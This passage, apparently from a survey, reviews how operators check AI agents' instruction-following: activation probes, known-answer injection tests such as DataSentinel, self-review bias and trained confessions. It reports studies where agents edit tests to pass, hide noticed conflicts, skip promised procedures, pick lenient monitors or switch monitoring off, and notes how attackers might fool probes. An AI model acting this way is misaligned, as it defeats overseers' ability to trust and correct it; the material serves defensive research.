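*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Google DeepMind prepared probes for a commercial product. The probes are meant to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks, not to test whether Gemini follows its instructions, but a probe for instruction-following would face the same problems of cost and long inputs.

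A probe needs little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a review by a language model. Its error was 2.64% on their combined measure, which penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same inputs. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could be different on another sample.

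Long inputs caused the worst failures. A basic probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that score 9 each, and all harmless tokens score −1. In a 50-token message, the average is 1, and a probe with a cut-off of zero flags it. In a 10,000-token message, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses the same request. Using the highest score instead would catch both, but a very long input has many more harmless tokens that could score high by chance.

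The results for probes trained only on short inputs follow this pattern:

| How the checker reaches its verdict | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
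| Review by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers selected the ten-token average. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Neither solved the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of requests that another model had reworded, while Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

The researchers also combined the two checkers. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Flash judges the cases in between. The combination sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and made fewer errors than either checker alone, although the error bars are again wide. Unlike a reviewer that sees only flagged cases, Flash can also correct the probe when its score wrongly favours "harmless" by a small margin, but not when a wrong score is very low or very high.

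Dong and colleagues found that the signal was strongest just before the agent began its reply and weaker after it had written a tool call. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) covers a related task, predicting whether a model will answer correctly, and reports that linear probes lost accuracy when the model could reason at different lengths. For one model at its highest reasoning setting, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a more complex probe scored 0.76. A probe that works on quick answers therefore needs a separate test on long reasoning.

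### Independence and retraining

A probe doesn't rely on the model to describe itself honestly. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked models to state which requests they were about to carry out, some answered with generic phrases or made up tasks, but their activations still distinguished clean documents from those with injected instructions. Anthropic has argued that a deceptive model may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, in which case a probe could detect deception that doesn't show in the output. An agent also can't persuade a probe with arguments, as it might persuade a second language model.

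A probe still depends on the activations of the model it checks. If an overeager agent's activations don't distinguish an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one, the probe can't either. Outside text also influences the activations, so an attacker who knows about the probe may be able to write text that makes the activations look harmless.

Retraining the model can also make a probe fail, because the probe's weights fit one version of the model. In the two-number example, suppose that after retraining, an injected instruction changes the activations by (1.6, −0.2) instead of (1.1, 1.6). The old probe's total is then −0.8, or a probability of 0.31, and it misses the attack. The first number alone still separates this case from a clean document at (0.3, 0.2), but someone has to train a new probe to use that difference.

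It is unclear how often retraining a model makes a probe unreliable. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test their probes on retrained versions of a model. Dong and colleagues trained new probes on two models as they were before the final stages of training, and these scored 0.964 and 0.945. The signal was therefore present both before and after those stages, but a single probe might not have worked on both versions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers a way to measure how training changes a model, which is to describe every version with the same set of internal features and calculate how much each feature's average activity rises or falls. A large change in the features a probe relies on would be a reason to test the probe again.

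Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by running the probe on a separate, stable model that reads the same text. Dong and colleagues found some evidence that this could work. When they fed other models' sessions to the small model Qwen3-8B, its probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. Using a separate model would also let operators check a commercial model whose activations are not available. However, the probe would measure only the stable model's response to the text, which may differ from the checked model's. The Qwen3-8B result also suggests that these probes mostly detect hostile text rather than anything specific to the checked model.

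An operator who keeps the probe on the model being checked can store labelled sessions, run them through each new version and retrain the probe if its scores get worse. Retraining need not take much data, as 256 examples were enough for an AUC of 0.909 on Qwen3-8B. Examples of injection are easy to produce by planting text, but examples of an agent exceeding a vague request are harder to collect because people first have to agree on what the request allowed.

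## Can a periodic test show that the instructions are still in force?

The checks described so far raise an alarm when they find something wrong. A checker that has crashed or was never switched on raises no alarm, and an operator may take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A periodic test instead raises an alarm when the system fails to give a regular sign that it is still doing its job.

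### The watchdog timer

Small computers that control machinery have long had a hardware test of this kind, called a watchdog timer. A counter runs down, and the program has to reset it to its starting value before it reaches zero. If a motor needs new settings every five milliseconds, the counter might take five milliseconds to run out. A working program resets the counter on each pass through its main loop. If the program hangs for any reason, the counter reaches zero and the timer restarts the processor.

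*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes the failure of Clementine, a spacecraft whose project team left the processor's built-in watchdog timer unused over the objections of the lead software designer. In May 1994, just after Clementine finished mapping the Moon, the processor locked up, apparently with the thrusters firing. The designers had written a timeout to shut off runaway thrusters, but it was software running on the same processor, so it hung too. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect before a hardware reset worked. By then the fuel was almost gone, and they had to abandon the next stage of the mission.

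A watchdog timer can also fail if the wrong part of the program resets it. Processors can run short routines, called interrupts, at fixed intervals regardless of what the main program is doing. If a programmer puts the reset in one of these, the timer never runs out, even when the main program has hung. *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* (2010) calls this worse in some ways than having no watchdog, because people believe they are protected. For systems that run several tasks, *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) says every task should have to report that it is running before the software resets the timer, since one running task is no evidence that the others are running.

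A windowed watchdog makes it harder for a faulty program to produce valid resets by accident, because it rejects resets that come too early as well as those that come too late. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* gives the example of a memory write that should take 4 milliseconds. If the write finishes in a few microseconds, something has gone wrong, and the watchdog detects the early reset. The window also catches a program stuck in a loop that resets the timer over and over.

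A question-and-answer watchdog issues a number, and the program has to calculate the correct reply. In a chip that Texas Instruments (2022) describes, the reply is four bytes in a fixed order, three in one time window and the last in the next. A program that keeps sending an old reply will fail when the number changes.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 limits how much fault detection a designer may claim for each type of watchdog. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* lists the limits:

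| Watchdog design | Highest coverage a designer may claim |
|---|---|
| Separate clock, no time window | Low |
| Separate clock and time window | Medium |
| Timing combined with a check that program steps ran in order | High |

The separate clock matters because a timer that shares the processor's clock stops when that clock stops, so its counter never reaches zero and the processor isn't restarted.

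### The known-answer test

The counterpart for language models is the known-answer test, which Yohei Nakajima proposed in a 2022 post. Software takes a piece of untrusted text, such as a web page, and puts an instruction in front of it: repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows. The key is a random string, so whoever wrote the page cannot know it. If the model's output contains the key, the text passes. If the key is missing, the text has probably displaced the instruction, as a prompt injection would. In symbols, the checker flags a text x when

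k ∉ g(s + x),

where k is the key, s is the planted instruction and g(s + x) is the model's output after reading both.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a text that passes and one that fails, using the key DGDSGNH. The first text is a sentence from a film review praising a story about two misfits, and the model outputs the key. The second is the same sentence followed by a request to classify another, scathing review as positive or negative. The model outputs "negative" without the key, so the checker flags the text. This injected request is harmless, but an order to forward somebody's inbox could also stop the model from outputting the key.

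In an earlier benchmark, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, compared this test with simpler detectors. They used seven standard datasets, for tasks such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarising news, and took 100 clean texts from each. Against the strongest of five kinds of injection, GPT-4 gave these results, with ranges across the seven tasks:

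| Method | Injected texts missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask GPT-4 whether to let the text through | 0% | 15–93% |
| Known-answer test | 0–12% | 0–7% |

Asking the model directly caught every injection, but it would also have blocked much of the ordinary text. The known-answer test looks far better here, but it did much worse against some weaker kinds of injection, especially when the real task was to correct grammar. In the worst case, 86 of 100 injected texts passed the test. When GPT-4 then received those 86 texts with the real task, it gave the same answer for about 80 of them as it would have given to the attacker's request alone.

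With those 80 texts, the model still followed the planted instruction but no longer followed the real one. A likely reason is that the planted instruction is to ignore the text, while the real one is to correct the text's grammar, which the model can't do if it ignores the text.

### DataSentinel's easily misled detector

A model that resists injection makes a poor detector because it will output the key whether or not the text contains an injected instruction. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a detector to be unusually easy to mislead. They started with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated two steps for three rounds. First, they used software to search for injected texts that would redirect a working model but still let the detector output the key. Then they trained the detector to stop outputting the key on those texts while still outputting it on clean ones.

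The second step minimises a single quantity. If p(x) is the probability that the detector outputs the key after reading x, then at the researchers' default setting the quantity is

average of −ln p(clean text) − average of −ln p(injected text).

Suppose the detector outputs the key with probability 0.9 on every clean text and 0.2 on every injected one. The quantity is then −ln 0.9 + ln 0.2 = 0.11 − 1.61 = −1.50. If training moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, it falls to 0.01 − 4.61 = −4.60. Lowering the first term reduces false alarms, and lowering the second reduces misses. Training used 500 summarisation examples and took about three hours on one graphics card, at a rental cost of about 90 cents.

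The researchers tested the detector on the same seven kinds of task, with nine existing kinds of injection and 35,700 injected texts. Here are the results for one of the harder kinds. Misses are averages over the seven real tasks, with ranges across the injected tasks:

| Method | Injected texts missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model directly | 8–100% | 89–100% |
| PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta | 0% | 60–100% |
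| Ordinary known-answer test | 0–21% | 1–10% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Across all nine kinds, DataSentinel missed at most 7% in any setting. It took about 1.6 seconds per text, roughly a tenth of the time the working model needed for its task. A detector with a billion parameters did nearly as well in 0.7 seconds.

The false-alarm rate is based on only 700 clean texts. The detector flagged one of them, so the true rate for such texts could be as high as about 0.8%. The texts were also short and mostly free of instructions, unlike the emails and project files that an agent reads. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless instructions, as the activation probes did. DataSentinel also depends on the planted text containing a foreign instruction. In a test where the planted text only had to change the answer to the same question, it missed 87% of the planted texts.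 *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) later reported that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that further training cannot easily remove.

### Testing the text or testing the session

DataSentinel runs on a separate model, usually before the working model reads the text. It can therefore block text that fails the check, and its planted instruction never enters the working session. But its result only shows how the separate model responded to one text, not whether the working model has drifted from its instructions over fifty turns or lost a rule when its context was compacted.

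Using the same model for both the test and the work doesn't remove the gap. Liu and colleagues tried this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injection. Under an attack tailored to the test, 99% of injected texts passed on one model and 95% on the other. Of these texts, 5% and 4% respectively also redirected the working model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model having one instruction during the test and another during the work.

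A test inside the working session avoids this problem. For instance, an operator could add an instruction to the system prompt to end every reply with a marker word, and have a small program check for it. If the word disappears, the model may have lost other instructions as well. This check uses almost no extra resources, and it tests the model on the session's real history, including any summaries.

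A fixed marker can keep appearing after the system prompt has lost most of its influence, just as an interrupt can keep resetting a watchdog timer after the main program has hung. After thirty replies that end in the same word, the model may add the word to the next reply by copying the pattern. A question-and-answer test would be harder to pass by copying. For example, the system prompt could tell the model to end each reply with the first word of the user's latest message, which the model can't copy from its earlier replies.

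Software can also copy the session's context, add a test question to the copy, and discard the copy after reading the answer, so the working session contains no trace of the test. However, the model's answer to a question may not show whether it will follow its instructions in the real session, where the next step may be a tool call.

### What survives when the test passes

A model can follow both the test instruction and an injected one in the same reply. DataSentinel's rule only requires the key to appear somewhere in the output, so "DGDSGNH negative" would pass even though the model also carried out the injected request. An email assistant could also forward the inbox and then end its reply with the marker word. A pass shows that the test instruction still has an effect, but the model may be ignoring the operator's other instructions.

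In the long programming sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, the first compaction summary dropped about one rule in three. Suppose a session has three rules and a marker instruction that the test checks, and each has a one-in-three chance of being lost, independently of the others. About 70% of sessions then lose at least one rule (1 − (2/3)³). In two thirds of those sessions, the marker survives and the test misses the loss. The test catches more losses if summaries tend to drop instructions together, and fewer if the summarising model keeps the marker because it looks unusual.

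A good watchdog requires a sign from every task, so the equivalent here would be a separate test for each rule. Checking only whether the model remembers the rule isn't enough. The models Kruthof tested restated their constraints almost perfectly but made proposals that departed from them. A more direct test of the refund rule would give a copy of the agent a made-up request to refund an order that nobody has returned, with no real money involved. This tests behaviour, but someone has to write a case for each rule, which is impossible for a limit the user never stated.

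Recovering from a failed test is also harder for a language model than for a processor. Restarting a processor returns it to a known state, but a language model restarted from the same transcript may read the same hostile text again or continue the drift already in the transcript, as many models did in the trading experiments. Reloading the original instructions and leaving out the suspect material would be safer, but would lose some of the work.

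### Repeating the test

Repeating a test makes it more likely to catch a failing session, but often by less than it seems. Suppose that such a session passes any one test with probability q. The chance that it passes all k tests is q^k only if passing the earlier tests doesn't change its chance of passing the later ones. With q = 0.2 and three tests, that would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

If some failing sessions are harder to detect than others, a first pass makes a second more likely. Here are three groups of failing sessions that all have the same average result on a single test:

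| Chance of passing each test | Pass one test | Pass three | Pass ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every session | 20% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.8 for a fifth of sessions, 0.05 for the rest | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 for a fifth of sessions, 0 for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row is a fair approximation when software repeats the same test on the same text. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 with nearly all randomness turned off and found that the remaining randomness had little effect on their results. Most of the 86 texts that passed would have passed again.

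The interval between tests matters too. If tests run every ten minutes, q = 0.2 and results are independent, a lasting departure would continue for 7.5 minutes on average before a test detected it. An agent can delete a mailbox in far less time, and if it then returns to its task, the next test may find nothing wrong. More frequent tests would detect lasting departures sooner but add false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, again assuming independence, 50 tests would wrongly flag about 39% of sessions with no departure.

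Changing the planted instruction for each test should make the results less alike, because a text that leaves one instruction in force may displace another. Changing the instruction won't help detect a session that follows the attacker's instructions as well as every planted one.

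## Can a model judge and report its own compliance?

The easiest way for an operator to check a model is to ask it whether its last action stayed within the user's limits, because it has already read the instructions and the session. Coding agents do something similar when they review their own changes before submitting them. The model's answer can be wrong because it misjudges what it did, or because it judges correctly but doesn't say so. Researchers have mostly studied these two failures separately, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

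### Three ways to ask

Suppose an agent has just refunded an order that the customer never returned, and the operator wants a risk rating from 0 to 10. The same model can supply the rating in three ways:

- In the same reply, if the operator tells the model to act and rate the action in one response.
- In a later turn, if software waits for the refund and then adds a message asking for a rating.
- In a fresh context, if software opens a new conversation, pastes in the instructions and the refund as text from the user, and asks there.

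A chat model's context marks each passage as coming from the user or from the model. In the first two arrangements, the refund appears in the model's own turn, while in a fresh context it appears in the user's turn. The model's weights are the same throughout, and the description of the refund can be too.

Follow-up questions are popular because they require little extra computation. The software keeps the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so a question at the end of a 100,000-token session adds perhaps a few hundred tokens to process. A fresh context may have to process all 100,000 again. Some of the checks described earlier are also follow-up questions. AgentSpec can prompt an agent to re-examine its plan, and a periodic test can put a question to a copy of the session. Anything that distorts a model's judgment of its own turn could affect both checks.

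### The self-correction blind spot

Models were poor at finding their own mistakes in early experiments. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that a model gives worse feedback on its own answers when it has no access to the correct ones. The model may not know enough to recognise the mistake, or it may know enough but not use that knowledge.

Tsui separated the two explanations by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model's own turn already contains the answer 3. The model in his example stops there and corrects nothing. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies that the answer is 2. It clearly knows the sum, so ignorance can't explain the first result. Tsui's measure is

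blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering from errors falls when the errors are in its own turn rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 28% in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

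Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary chat datasets he examined, at least half of the examples contained no self-correction words such as "wait" or "however". Training one small model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which are trained on many such examples, had a small blind spot or none. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) still treats the cause as an open question.

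Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in use. When he took errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%, so they were able to catch at least that share. His test also measures whether a model corrects itself without being prompted, whereas a runtime check prompts it directly.

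### Self-attribution bias

Asking outright doesn't solve the problem. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of the same actions in all three arrangements. The title is their term for a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They say they tested ten models but list eleven, the newest of which is GPT-5, from 2025.

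The experiments cover three main kinds of work. For code correctness, a model wrote a patch for a real software issue and rated it, and the project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. For code risk, the researchers planted comments in the project's files that looked like notes from its maintainers and asked for insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model followed the comment, then had the model rate the patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. For computer use, models judged actions such as responding to a phishing email or forwarding confidential documents from a simulated company inbox.

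The clearest result comes from code correctness. Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for activation probes. Here it is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a faulty one:

| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

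An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging a patch without running it, so operators shouldn't expect that figure on their own code. The drop matters more, because it happened when the model's leniency raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones. This made the ratings least reliable on faulty patches, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch.

In one of the code-risk settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection when the patch appeared as its own work. Separately, the injected text may also reach the self-check and influence it directly. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal, with the high rating given to its own action, was five to ten times less common.

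The computer-use results warrant more caution than the coding results. In a fresh context, the model rated an action that somebody might take, while in the other arrangements it rated one that it had apparently already taken. That difference, rather than authorship, could explain some of the shift. It doesn't affect the coding results, because a patch is a proposal in every arrangement. The researchers also excluded computer-use cases in which a model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one.

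#### Why naming the author changes little

Telling a model that somebody else wrote the patch may not remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues tested the effect of stated authorship in fresh contexts, using prompts that named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted substantially when a model rated a patch it had actually written, in a conversation that showed it doing so.

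In the coding tests, the bias seems to depend on both the patch appearing in the model's own turn and the model having written it, because the bias often disappeared when the patch in that turn came from another model. The researchers infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, and they suggest that training a model to behave as one coherent agent may distort its judgment of what it has done. On that view, a statement about who wrote the patch is just another claim in the prompt, but the model's next words have to be consistent with a patch in its own turn. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it.

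An explanation also has to account for Tsui's result, in which models left planted errors uncorrected even though they hadn't written them. The results may differ because Khullar's models were asked to check the text and Tsui's were not. A model may be less likely to volunteer a correction when an error appears in its own turn, whatever the source of the error. When asked directly, it may judge text from elsewhere fairly but be lenient with text it wrote itself. Nobody has tested this directly.

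#### Longer reasoning

Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget on the code-risk task and found no consistent effect on its leniency. If the leniency came from haste, more reasoning should have reduced it. The result is less surprising if the bias comes from the conversation, because the model still reasons from that same conversation and can use the extra reasoning to justify an action as easily as to question it.

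In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that this happens because the interaction then looks less like the model's own output. If so, the reasoning reduces the bias by accident rather than by improving the model's judgment. Reasoning models did much better than others on Tsui's test, so a model that can correct an error midway through an answer may still judge its finished action unfairly.

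### Why a self-check can pass its tests and fail in use

Developers usually test a checker on a fixed set of labelled actions so they can reuse the labels for each new version. Most of these actions come from people or other models, and self-attribution bias is weakest on such actions. Claude Sonnet 4 achieved an AUROC of 0.99 when rating GPT-5's patches, even when they were presented as Claude's own, while GPT-5 achieved 0.89 or 0.92 when rating its own patches. This comparison alone doesn't isolate the bias because the raters were different models. Khullar and colleagues therefore also had each model rate every other model's patches, and the largest shifts mostly occurred when a model rated its own.

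If a model rates its own faulty work too highly, a fixed cut-off can miss more of it. As an invented example, suppose a model's correctness ratings for other models' faulty patches follow a bell curve with an average of 3 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Rejecting everything rated below 6 catches about 95% of these patches. If the model rates its own faulty patches two points higher, the same cut-off catches about 71% of them. Its ratings of working patches might hardly change, in which case the operator would see no extra false alarms or other sign of the problem.

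Testing on a fixed collection of texts can even make a model seem too hard on itself. In one test on prepared essays, seven of ten models in the paper's ranking judged the text more harshly on average when it was presented as their own, although the paper describes lenient shifts as more common overall.

In a better test, the model acts and then rates its own compliance in the format that the operator will use. The correct verdict comes from a source other than the model, such as a test suite or a human reviewer. This takes more work because every new version of the model produces new actions that need new verdicts. For vague requests, people have to provide all the verdicts because a test suite can't determine what the user meant.

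### What a fresh context fixes

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a judgment. Auto mode and Auto-review already do this by sending the action to a separate model call. For an operator who relies on follow-up questions, the change requires little engineering, and its main drawback is the extra reading.

A reviewer with a fresh context relies on the material that software gives it, and a compacted summary may have dropped the limits the user set. The reviewer also has the same weights as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes even if it doesn't treat the work as its own.

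The size of the bias in practice is also uncertain. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not study sessions with many turns or compaction. Some of the computer-use actions came from other sources, and for the same-reply arrangement the researchers used actions that a model had generated without also being asked for a rating. Both choices could have made the bias look smaller than it is. In a session of several hours, the bias might grow as the model's own output fills the context, or shrink as summaries replace the original text.

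### Preference for a model's own style

A related bias remains even in a fresh context. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts from people or other models. It can occur even if the model doesn't recognise which texts are its own. According to research cited by Khullar and colleagues, self-preference comes from familiarity, because a model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, including its own.

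Tests of self-preference compare different texts, so a model might prefer its own text just because it is better written. Quality and style can't explain self-attribution bias, because tests for it present the same text in two positions. Moving a text to a fresh context changes its position but keeps the wording that makes it familiar to the model.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with objectively correct answers to separate justified from harmful self-preference. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified because their answers were better. When capable models were wrong, however, they favoured their own answers more strongly than weaker models did. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference but had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, which is some evidence that the two biases have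 different causes.

Self-preference is probably the smaller concern when checking whether a model follows instructions, because the reviewer usually judges one action against a rule and has no other text to compare it with. It matters more if an operator has a model choose between several agents' work and one of the agents is a copy of that model.

### What models report without special training

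Even a model that judges its own action correctly must still report that judgment. A model's promise in advance to follow a procedure is poor evidence that it will. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked models to open each file in a set individually, without scripts. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took a shortcut. Across 60 sessions with the default wording, six models, all from 2025 or earlier, never followed the procedure. Removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised compliance to about 75%, so the models were able to follow the procedure.

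Shin argues that nobody can reliably detect this gap from the model's text alone, and nine people who read only the text correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. The argument doesn't apply to a checker that has the tool log. A short program can count how many times the agent opened a file, so this instruction is better checked by a fixed rule than by self-report.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) provides newer evidence on what models disclose afterwards. Ozer and Nti gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. For example, one specification required a palindrome checker to ignore case and punctuation, but a test expected the checker to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but the prompt also included the rule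 that a task counted as accepted only when all tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes, respectively. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%, so in at least 68% they identified the conflict without clearly reporting it.

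Some of the cheating may have come from the prompt, which asked for two incompatible things. After a sentence was added saying that the specification takes priority, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 further episodes. Deliberate disobedience is therefore a less convincing explanation, but the agents still should have reported the contradiction, because a user would want to know about it however they resolved it.

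#### Reporting through a tool

An operator could give the agent a dedicated way to report itself. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open-weight models tools that open a channel to an AI or human monitor. The models answered questions designed to tempt them to misbehave, for instance by including a supposedly leaked answer. GPT-5 then judged from the whole session whether each model had misbehaved. When reporting was optional, the models made about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one.

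Requiring models to use at least one of the tools raised the ratio of reports to reportable cases to 87%, and rewarding them for using the tools raised it to 147%. At 147%, models filed more reports than there were cases to report, so neither figure measures recall. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b filed reports in about 72% of cases, although only about 57% warranted one.

Golchin and Wetter also state that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, but in one of their examples DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a case that the judge had rated as severe. The model described it as low severity and asked for the AI monitor to spare people the "burden". So the finding seems to be that models never labelled anything as severe, which is still a problem if only reports labelled severe go to a person.

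The experiment can't show whether the low reporting rate reflects unwillingness to report lapses or failure to detect them. The researchers infer unwillingness because all four models are good at using tools, but that skill doesn't establish that a model can recognise its own behaviour as something to report. The models mostly chose the AI monitor or a junior human reviewer over more senior reviewers, although the tool descriptions differed only in the monitor's name. The researchers interpret this as a preference for leniency. In one arrangement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs. Whatever the reason for these results, the model being checked should not decide who reviews it or when the review ends.

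General questions about behaviour are even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would act in a described situation. Their predictions were almost uncorrelated with what they did (a correlation of 0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. An operator who wants to know about a particular action has to ask about that action.

### Training a model to confess

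In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for training models to report their own misbehaviour. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession. When the aim is to check compliance, the confession lists the instructions that applied and states whether the answer met each one. For example, an airline's AI agent might list the rule that large refunds need a supervisor's approval, report that it issued one without asking, and mark the rule as broken.

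Whether training encourages a model to confess depends on how the confession is rewarded. Suppose a model cheats on a task and the grader doesn't notice, so the answer earns 1 point. If a single score covers both the answer and the confession, admitting the cheating could reduce that score to 0, and training would favour concealment. If the confession has its own score, the model keeps the point for its answer either way and earns a second point by admitting the cheating. The confession then reveals the cheating but doesn't discourage it, because the answer still earns its point. OpenAI accepts a similar trade-off when it leaves the reward unchanged for an attempt that a monitor has flagged.

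*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the outcome as low false-negative rates, meaning that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour they were meant to reveal. Such rates count only misbehaviour that the evaluators could identify by other means. Training has the same limit, because a grader can reward an honest confession only if it can tell whether the model complied. If the grader misses the same violation as the model, it will reward the model for falsely stating that it followed every instruction.

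Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as one technique that presents the judged content as the model's own, so a confession could suffer from self-attribution bias. An honesty reward might train the bias away, but they did not test this.

#### Admitting hidden instructions

Related work shows how far a small amount of honesty training can carry over and what its drawbacks are. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers a school-level question and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. Half of the answers are correct. Nothing in the training data concerned instructions or agents.

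The researchers then gave the trained model a secret goal in its system prompt and told it not to disclose the goal. For example, an agent arranging travel for conference visitors had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. The untrained model always denied having such a goal. The trained model admitted it so reliably that the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98. When there was no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

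This is impressive, but a compliance report must also cover whether the model followed its instructions. The model described what its prompt had told it to do, whether or not it had done it, and it achieved the secret goals in 45–100% of runs, depending on the task. The training didn't make it any less likely to pursue them. An operator could use such a model to find out which instructions it has been given, but would still need the tool log to find out what it did.

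The training also made the models less accurate. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reported that models trained with the original recipe gave wrong answers to 43% of a set of factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before the training. With their own version of the recipe, the figure was 48%. This is probably because half of the training examples show the model giving a false answer, so it learns to give false answers as well as to admit them.

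They tried to solve this by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 actually makes. Its error rate on the same questions was then 11%, close to the 9% they measured for the untrained model on a repeat run. But most of the honesty no longer carried over to a prompt that told the model to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. With that prompt, the model trained on invented mistakes was 48 percentage points more likely to confess to a mistake after a wrong answer than after a right one. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training.

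Training the model to admit mistakes it made only occasionally worked no better than training it to admit mistakes it made most of the time. This counts against the explanation that the model believes its own mistakes and so learns nothing from admitting them. These results come from one model and mostly from a single training run per method. Still, they show that a model can be honest on examples like those in its training and not elsewhere, so operators should test confessions on kinds of departure from instructions that the model wasn't trained on.

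*Split Personality Training* avoids the damage by putting the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model works, so training the reviewer can't change the model's ordinary answers. Golchin and Wetter describe another approach, training agents to call a reporting tool when they scheme. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

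#### Rules that the model can't list

A confession that goes through the instructions one by one can omit some. The model can read instructions in the system prompt unless compaction has removed them, but rules that a developer trained into the model are not written anywhere in its context.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter. The share of ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the trained model named an average of 0.16 ingredients out of the five with one training method and 0.07 with another. The untrained model named 0.48, so all three versions named almost none.

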